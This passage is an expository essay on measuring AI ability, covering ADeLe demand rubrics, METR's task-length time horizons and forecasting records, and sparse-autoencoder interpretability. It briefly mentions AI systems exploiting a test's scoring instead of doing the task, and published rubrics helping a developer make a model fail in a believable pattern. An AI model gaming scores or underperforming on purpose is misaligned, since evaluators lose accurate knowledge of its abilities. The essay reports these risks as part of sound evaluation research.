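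The supplement applies the same check to tests of reasoning, where published results seem to conflict. One of DeepSeek's distilled models scores near the maximum on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but gets 61.8 percent on the easier half of OlymMATH, an olympiad-style benchmark, and 13.3 percent on the harder half. Someone could use the first score to argue that the model reasons and the last to argue that it doesn't. Zhou and colleagues rate GSM8K near the bottom of the reasoning scales and most of the harder half of OlymMATH at level 4. They find that GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, is hard mainly because of the knowledge it requires. Its most difficult subset demands slightly less reasoning than the full set, although companies often cite scores on it as evidence of reasoning.

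They make a similar argument about *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. It reported that reasoning models solve small versions of puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but fail on larger ones. Moving n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 7 discs need 127 moves and 10 discs need 1,023. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time would finish the 7-disc puzzle 88 percent of the time and the 10-disc puzzle 36 percent of the time. The ratings suggest that larger puzzles mostly increase volume, while the demand for reasoning stays moderate.

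Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* presents these results as ending a long debate by showing that AI can reason, but only to a point. The ratings do show that the conflicting scores are compatible, but they settle the puzzle case only for people who accept the rubric's distinction between reasoning and volume. Someone who counts carrying out a long procedure without error as part of reasoning would read the same scores as a failure to reason.

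The rubrics also need validating. In their 1955 paper on construct validity, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that an unobservable trait gets its meaning from a network of laws connecting it to other traits and to things people can observe. Agreement among raters doesn't establish such laws, because raters can agree on how to apply a definition that corresponds to nothing in the model. Successful prediction is better evidence, and ADeLe has some, but only for the link between rated demands and correct answers.

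### Whether a missing ability explains a failure

Zhou and colleagues say that their method gives causal explanations as well as predictions. For instance, they attribute the failure in the four-ability example to the second ability. Such explanations may be circular. An ability of 2 means, by definition, that the model succeeds about half the time at level 2 and less often above it. Saying that it failed a level-4 task because its ability was only 2 therefore comes close to saying that it failed because it usually fails tasks like this.

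GPT-4o rates a task from its text, without seeing how the tested model answered, and the model's ability is estimated from its results on many other items. The explanation can therefore be wrong, and sometimes it is. For example, GPT-4o correctly answered a ten-option question about treating back pain in a cancer patient, although both the human raters and GPT-4o had rated the question's knowledge demand at 5. The team says that in such cases either the raters were mistaken or some uncertainty outside the 18 scales affected the result. That may be true, but if every exception is explained this way, no result could count against the scales.

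Woodward ties explanation to intervention. On his account, supporting a causal claim would require rewriting the failed task to lower its second demand from 4 to 1 while keeping the others the same, then checking whether the model succeeds. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring such counterfactuals, but their data are answers to existing questions, on which the demands tend to rise together. For instance, the abstraction scale has correlations above 0.8 with two others.

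Existing benchmarks that come in two versions don't solve the problem either. RIMO has one set of olympiad problems with numerical answers and another that asks for proofs, and models do worse on the proofs. The RIMO paper attributes the drop to weak mathematical reasoning. But the proof version also demands more writing and comprehension skill and is graded by a stricter method, so the scores don't show which difference caused the drop.

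The supplement also gives a formula that predicts success without any training, a result that fits poorly with the idea of one missing ability. For each scale, the formula applies the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used for whole benchmarks, here with a slope of 1, to the gap between the model's ability and the task's demand.

For the four-ability example, this gives 73, 12, 95 and 88 percent. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the model's chance of success is 12 percent, which fits the prediction of failure. But Zhou and colleagues average the values. Ignoring guessing, the geometric mean is 52 percent, and the type of average that predicted best (AUROC 0.757) gives 57 percent. With 18 scales, a single shortfall would lower the average even less.

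The formula that predicts best is an average, so a strength in one ability partly makes up for a weakness in another. Averaging may predict best only because it smooths out noise in the individual ratings. The supplement reports three kinds of average but no formula closer to the weakest-link rule, so the question is open. Until someone tests that rule, the explanation in the example is better read as a hypothesis about where to look than as a finding about why the model failed.

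The choice of categories is also open to doubt. The scales derive from a list of 14 abilities that earlier researchers compiled from human psychology, animal cognition and AI. Ilić and Gignac's human-based structure failed, which is a reason to be wary of such lists. Zhou and colleagues reply that people have to be able to understand the categories, that ADeLe leaves out those that make little sense for machines, such as processing speed, and that others can extend the list. They also compared ADeLe with Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals into six levels, and with a taxonomy of six task types, such as summarising and retrieving information. The two taxonomies each reached an AUROC of only 0.659 on familiar tasks, but they are weak competitors because both are far coarser than ADeLe. A set of 18 scales derived from the models' own patterns of error would be harder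 to beat.

The list also seems to describe some models better than others. Logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for predicting the Llama models but did not make the top ten for DeepSeek's. All the models are rated on the same scales, but the team fits each model's curves and forest separately, so the method doesn't require the models to have anything else in common. No equation relates an ability to a model's size or training, so evaluators have to measure the curves afresh for each model.

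A co-author of the study, who acknowledges being biased, argues in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* that the method could make AI models safer. The piece opens with the puzzle that systems which handle advanced mathematics can struggle with a long game of Pokémon. ADeLe's battery contains nothing like that game, only text questions with checkable answers. The 2024 model o1 already got 84 percent of them right, and stronger models would leave few failures to predict. Zhou and colleagues propose re-rating the items now at 5+ on a second rubric that runs from 5 to 10+, and adding harder questions. The project's public page, *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes the work as a collaborative effort, so outsiders may do some of this. The team warns that publishing the rubrics could help a developer make a capable model fail in a believable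 pattern.

The scales have a bigger gap in covering agents, because agents work through many steps and can recover from mistakes along the way. Volume, which records how long a task takes a competent person, comes closest to describing their work. Zhou and colleagues included it as a factor to control for, while the evaluators at METR use that length of time as their main measure of what a model can do.

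## Task length as a measure of ability: METR's time horizon

Hours are easier to interpret than points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because anyone can picture a job that takes a programmer an hour. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, therefore measured models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time human experts need, and models usually work several times faster on the tasks they complete.

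### From timed experts to a horizon

The team used 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 are mostly software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and speeding up a trade-testing program 30-fold takes about 8 hours.

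METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to a few very slow people. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

Each model then tried each task about eight times. For every model, the team fitted the curve

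p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory, except that a task's difficulty comes from a stopwatch instead of from the models' own answers. If β is 0.86, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon, and 20 percent of the time on tasks five times as long.

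GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizons of the leading models grew roughly exponentially with release date, doubling every 207 days (95 percent confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Extending this trend puts a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### Too few tasks that models fail

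METR has since changed both the tasks and the calculation. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded METR's task set to 228 tasks. The change left the estimated doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, but shortened the estimate for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12.

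A correction can matter that much because the best models now fail few of the tasks. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model passes nearly all of them, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond most of the data, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's rule for fitting the trend excludes such models, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026).

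METR published new results on November 20 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. It also gives the doubling time on the earlier chart as four months, close to the figure for models since 2023.

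### A constant chance of failing

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that for every minute of human work in a task, a model runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake. Its chance of success then halves with every additional h minutes, as the amount of a radioactive substance halves with each half-life:

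p = 2^(−t/h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h

So for every model, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth as long. Kwa's curve doesn't fix these ratios, because β can take any value. Ord also suggested a mechanism, in which a long task is a chain of steps and failing any one of them fails the task.

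Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. The ratio varies more in METR's figures for individual models. In the table, the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and those for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The figures for Opus 4.6 are METR's from February 2026, before the correction.

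| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 min | 18 min | 20 min | 0.36 |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 h | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |

The prediction is accurate for one model and fails for the other three. The steady fall in the ratio may not be real, since these figures come from different versions of the test and the last figure depends on a few very long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 26 models to compare how well several curves predicted data withheld from the fit. Curves with the same β for all models predicted better than curves with a separate β for each model on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared β, the ratio is the same for every model.

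Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts that the risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. The evidence was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which one can write as

p = 2^(−(t/h)^K)

If K is 1, this is Ord's original curve, and if K is below 1, the failure rate declines. A ratio of one fifth between the two horizons implies a K of about 0.7. The curves differ most on long tasks, which are also the tasks METR has the fewest of. With that ratio, a task four times as long as the horizon has a 16 percent chance of success on the Weibull curve and 23 percent on Kwa's, while Ord's original curve gives it 6 percent.

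A declining failure rate might mean that models getting through the early steps have understood the problem, but it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model's half-life is 20 minutes on half of the tasks and 200 minutes on the other half. The failure rate is constant on every task, but over the whole set the 50% horizon is 52 minutes and the 80% horizon is 13 minutes, a quarter as long. METR's data suggest a mixture. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk of failure depended only on length, most of these tasks would have had mixed results. Ord's mechanism may therefore hold for individual tasks, each with its own failure rate, but then a task's length is not enough to predict success on it.

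### Whose hours, and what kind of work

A time horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own programming work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates fit the contractors' times. METR therefore advises interpreting a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours.

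Uncertainty about the human times affects the horizons more than their doubling time. If every human time were overestimated threefold, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but never changed the doubling time by more than 10 percent. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should and the doubling time would change, but this possible bias remains untested.

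Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for models barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The kind of work makes a larger difference. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Kwa's team rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same pace on both. In the November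 results, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a rough check against real work. It estimates that from March to October, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for those that would take four to eight. Drawing Kwa's curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, which is fairly close to METR's pace, but the horizons are much shorter than the roughly 12 hours that Opus 4.6 had already reached on METR's tasks in February. Success also varied by type of work, from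 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart. Naam finds that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of task AI can complete in real research, and that the gap is widening. The gap is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as forecasts of what a model can do in an office. It is less certain that the gap is widening, since Naam relies partly on the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon over a short period, from June to October.

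A time horizon also depends on the scaffold, the software a model needs to run commands and see the results. METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it, and checks that it has a large enough token budget. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. A horizon therefore measures a system, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, and a better scaffold could lengthen it without any change to the network.

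### Task length and the calendar

A given model fairly consistently succeeds less often on longer tasks. This held for models released over six years, and a single shared β works well for all of them, which suggests that they differ mainly in one number, h. But length is probably not the cause of the lower success rate. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because the problems are independent, so its measure of length already includes some judgement about how the parts of a task connect. Models also do badly on some tasks that people finish in seconds, and well on some that people find hard, which may be one reason ADeLe treats volume as only one of its scales.

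Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in the curves, so nothing in the method requires horizons to grow exponentially over the years. Time alone doesn't make a model more capable either, since a finished model kept in storage for a year would have the same horizon as before. The release date is a proxy for computing power, research staff and new training methods, on which the industry has been spending more and more. In Woodward's terms, the trend would not hold under an intervention on that spending.

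The trend has not been very stable. o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Extrapolating from there to February 2026 gives about 5 hours with Kwa's long-run doubling time, and about 8 hours with the faster doubling time of 143 days that the team saw among 2024 models. METR measured about 12 hours, on its newer set of tasks. Extrapolating from 12 hours to the end of 2026 gives roughly 40, 70 or 150 hours, depending on whether one uses the doubling time since 2019, 2023 or 2024.

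AI may now be affecting the rate of progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is right, better models shorten the time to the next improvement, so a formula with a fixed doubling time is wrong.

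### How forecasters have done

People who extrapolated such trends have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table adds the median forecasts for 2025 from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and a forecast from the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics, LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming, and Cybench tests hacking.

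| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (median) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 (median) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| 80% horizon, end of 2026 (Todd) | 6 hours | On track in October 2026 |
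| 50% horizon, end of 2026 (single forecaster) | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February 2026 |

The most instructive forecasting error was on FrontierMath. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected a score of 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. One mistake, by Todd's account, was to measure progress in percentage points, even though a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. Todd's forecasts also underestimated the pace. They imply that the odds of solving a problem would double about every eight months, but the odds doubled about every two months between the end of 2025 and September 2026.

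Todd gives another reason that applies to horizons too. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, but a curve fitted to past horizons could not have shown that it would, because that depended on what companies did next.

AI also advanced further in mathematics than the benchmarks suggested. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, partly because of an expected wide gap between solving hard problems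 with known answers and making new discoveries. Trends in benchmark scores and task lengths gave no estimate of that gap.

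## Features: whether a network has natural units to classify

Demand scales and time horizons describe a model by what it gets right. Interpretability researchers start from its parts, so they first have to decide what counts as a part. Astronomers never found a law about constellations, because the stars in one mostly lie at very different distances and only look close together from Earth. Planets are a better category because each is a single body that gravity acts on. If the features in a researcher's dictionary are more like constellations than planets, cataloguing more of them won't lead to laws.

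### Neurons with several apparent meanings

The neuron is the obvious candidate for a natural unit. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the case for it in *Zoom In*, a study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. To find out what a neuron did, they looked at the photographs that activated it most and generated images that activated it even more. Many neurons had a clear function, such as detecting curves at one angle or the heads of dogs. The team could also see how some neurons combined the outputs of others. For example, one car neuron took its input from neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels, and responded most strongly when the windows were at the top and the wheels at the bottom.

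Neuron 4e:55 was harder to explain because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The team noticed that in the layer after the car neuron, the car signal seemed to spread over neurons that mostly detected dogs. They guessed that the features were sharing neurons to save space, and the case became the first example of superposition.

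Neurons in language models looked like worse candidates for natural units. In a small model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The same year, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then predict from the description alone when the neuron would be active. The descriptions predicted activity well for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent.

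Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though many researchers took polysemantic neurons as evidence of it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons stores "French" along the direction (1, 1) and "legal text" along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But the features are not in superposition, because their directions are perpendicular, and anyone can recover "French" exactly by adding the two outputs and "legal text" by subtracting them.

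### Three features in two dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents meaningful concepts as directions in its activation space. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* quotes Anthropic's 2024 statement of it. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) gives the classic example. Subtracting the list of numbers that represents France from the one for Paris, then adding the one for Italy, gives a result close to the one for Rome. On this view, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature.

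A space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. A network with more features than that must either drop some or let them overlap. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied the choice in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

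For three features in two dimensions, the even arrangement places the directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair then overlaps by −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. Let a feature have strength 1 when it is present, and leave out b. If only feature 1 is present, then h = (1, 0), and reading h along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU removes the negative readings, so the reconstruction is perfect. With more features present, interference remains:

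| Features present | Readings | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 perpendicular directions and drop feature 3, which costs an error of 1 whenever feature 3 is present. If each feature is independently present with probability p, the average errors are

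overlapping: 1.5p² + 1.5p³

dropping one: p

When p is 5 percent, overlapping features gives a loss of 0.004, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature. When p is 80 percent, the losses are 1.73 and 0.80. They are equal when p is about 46 percent. Superposition therefore gives a lower loss when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together.

The trained networks stored more features when each feature was present less often. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always present stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a case like this, in which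 0.5 on one neuron and 0 on the other means "dog", while 1 and 0.5 means "apple". Large networks have room for many more features, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/64.

These networks only store features and read them back. A real network also has to compute with them, and the evidence that networks compute in superposition is weaker. One toy model seemed to calculate 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this result to a flaw in the set-up that mixed the inputs together. More broadly, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that the existence of some meaningful directions does not imply that everything a network does breaks down into such directions.

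### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

If features do overlap, a researcher has to separate them before counting them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. It has a large dictionary of items, each with its own direction. Given an activation x, it calculates a strength for every item and tries to rebuild x from the items it has switched on:

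f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here f is the list of strengths and the columns of W_d, each of length 1, are the items' directions. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalizes the total strength, which pushes the SAE to use only a few items at a time, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training doesn't specify what the items should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards by looking at the text that activates each one.

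Using this objective to find a network's real features assumes that they give the shortest description of its activations. This assumption can fail in a simple case. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "red" and one for "triangle". Using a separate item for each direction gives a penalty of 2λ. A single "red triangle" item, pointing along the diagonal, reconstructs the same activation at a strength of 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. An SAE with spare items will therefore tend to add the compound item, even if the network always handles colour and shape separately.

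Still, the early results were impressive. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues split 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 items in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal language. On a 14-point scale of how well a human rater could explain them, the median neuron scored 0 and the median item 12. In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million items on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The items included ones for immunology, errors in computer code, racism, deception and the Golden Gate Bridge. Lee reports that when Anthropic artificially strengthened the bridge item, Claude mentioned the bridge in every answer. This meets the causal part of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard for a representation, which a readable label alone would not meet.

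But the dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, yet the largest dictionary had items for only about 60 percent of them, and about 65 percent of that dictionary's items never activated. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, measured what was missing by replacing a model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction of them. The model then usually predicts text only as well as one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. By Hoffmann's formula, training with a hundredth of the computing power doubles the loss above the floor. Leo Gao, who had built SAEs for GPT-4, largely agreed, but proposed also judging SAEs by how well people can explain their items. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that nobody yet knew how to evaluate SAEs and guessed that they could still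 be useful.

### Whether the dictionary is an inventory

An incomplete list of features can still name real ones, as a list of half the planets would. For a taxonomy, it matters more whether different researchers arrive at the same list. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts that teams mapping the same model produced different maps.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training SAEs on the same layer of the same model with the same text, changing only the random numbers that training started from. They then paired the items of two dictionaries as closely as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its items pointed in nearly the same direction. For dictionaries of 131,072 items on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent were shared. The disagreement appeared in three language models and several SAE designs. It was smaller with the penalty described above than with TopK,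 a newer design that keeps only the k strongest items.

A defender of natural units can reply that both dictionaries may be samples from a larger set of features. If the model had about 437,000 features and each SAE learned 131,072 of them at random, 30 percent of the features in one dictionary would also appear in the other. Song and colleagues (2025) also showed that better training choices can raise the average similarity between TopK dictionaries to 0.80, where 1 means identical.

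If the sampling reply is right, a bigger dictionary should keep the old items and add the missing ones. Leask, Bussmann, Nanda and colleagues (2025) found that this is only partly true. They moved items one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some items improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others made it worse unless the team first removed a similar item, because the new items carried the same information in a finer form. Anthropic had seen items split this way in 2023, when one item for Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) became three in a larger dictionary.

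Leask's team then tested whether the finer items could themselves be broken down. They trained another SAE, with only 2,304 items, on the 49,152 directions in a dictionary for GPT-2. An item for Einstein split into items such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The small dictionary accounted for a little over half of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown was partial. Still, this is the result we would expect from the red triangle example, and it means that the units depend partly on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses.

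Some researchers accept this and say that the right level of detail depends on the purpose, just as a chemist may work with molecules or atoms. Others have changed the training method. Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once, so that the general items have to work without the specific ones and can't simply be replaced by them. This is a sensible fix, but the researcher still chooses the dictionary sizes.

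Heap and colleagues (2025, revised in 2026) took Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, replaced the parameters with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the activations. A language model then wrote a description of each item and used it to recognise text that would activate the item. The descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, though a random network has learned nothing. One possible reason is that the text already has structure, which random layers mostly preserve. For example, the word "London" produces similar activations each time, so an SAE can find an item for it.

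Heap's team agrees that some SAE features in trained models clearly come from learned computation, and a random network would not have produced text about the Golden Gate Bridge. But they question the usual use of readability as evidence. If a dictionary's features are about as readable on average whether or not the model was trained, a researcher cannot use readability to show that they are the model's own units.

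Comparisons with other methods are mixed. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that SAE items separate concepts better than the underlying neurons do. But *Methodological disaster zone*, a page from Stanford, points out that SAEs did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering it with them. Results like these led some laboratories to change their priorities. Overall, SAE dictionaries are useful but unstable, and a law stated in terms of their items would change with the random seed.

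### Cammarata's return to the neuron

Neurons do not have this problem, because they are part of the network and every researcher finds the same ones. On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project that could explain only 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

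His best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata reopened the familiar grid of images, spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might have in common, and answered that it was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

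He also withdrew the original example of superposition. The car signal does reach the dog neurons, but no later neuron decodes their combination as "car", as one would have to if the network were storing a car feature there. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right form.

Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames weak tools and a design that made the late layers learn badly. When he retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron responded to many kinds of car in the small networks, while separate neurons responded to specific cars in the large ones. He did not find small networks combining unrelated things in one neuron,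 although the toy models suggest that a network short of space would do this.

Where neurons do have several meanings, Cammarata usually finds what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and grows offshoots from it during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the letters "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the mixture arbitrary. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to Base64 web addresses and some Bengali. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's finding that the addresses, once decoded, also contained "pr" words. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that he no longer thinks of neurons as nouns but as control flow, gates that let some signals into a region of the network and keep others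 out.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron can output positive or negative numbers, which may play different roles, so the audit treats each sign as a separate "pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look slightly better, because a neuron with unrelated jobs on its positive and negative sides counts as two poles with one job each. If poles were independent, a 90 percent rate would mean that only 81 percent of neurons had one main job on each side.

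The figures also depend on how weak an activation the auditor considers. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. He says the percentage changes with the threshold and with what counts as "one thing", and should be taken as a rough indication.

The rise in the share of readable neurons from 1.7 to 90 percent is not a like-for-like comparison, as Mowshowitz points out, because the models and the criteria both changed. Cammarata's new audit of GPT-2 XL, reported by Hindustan Times, is a fairer comparison because it examines the same network that gave 1.7 percent in 2023. In a random sample of 500 neurons, he found that about 70 percent had one main meaning, with a sampling error of about 4 points either way. But the old criterion required a description to predict a neuron's activity, while the new one requires a judgement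 about its main meaning. Some of the gain must come from better AI tools and some from the easier criterion, but nobody has published how much comes from each.

### The objections

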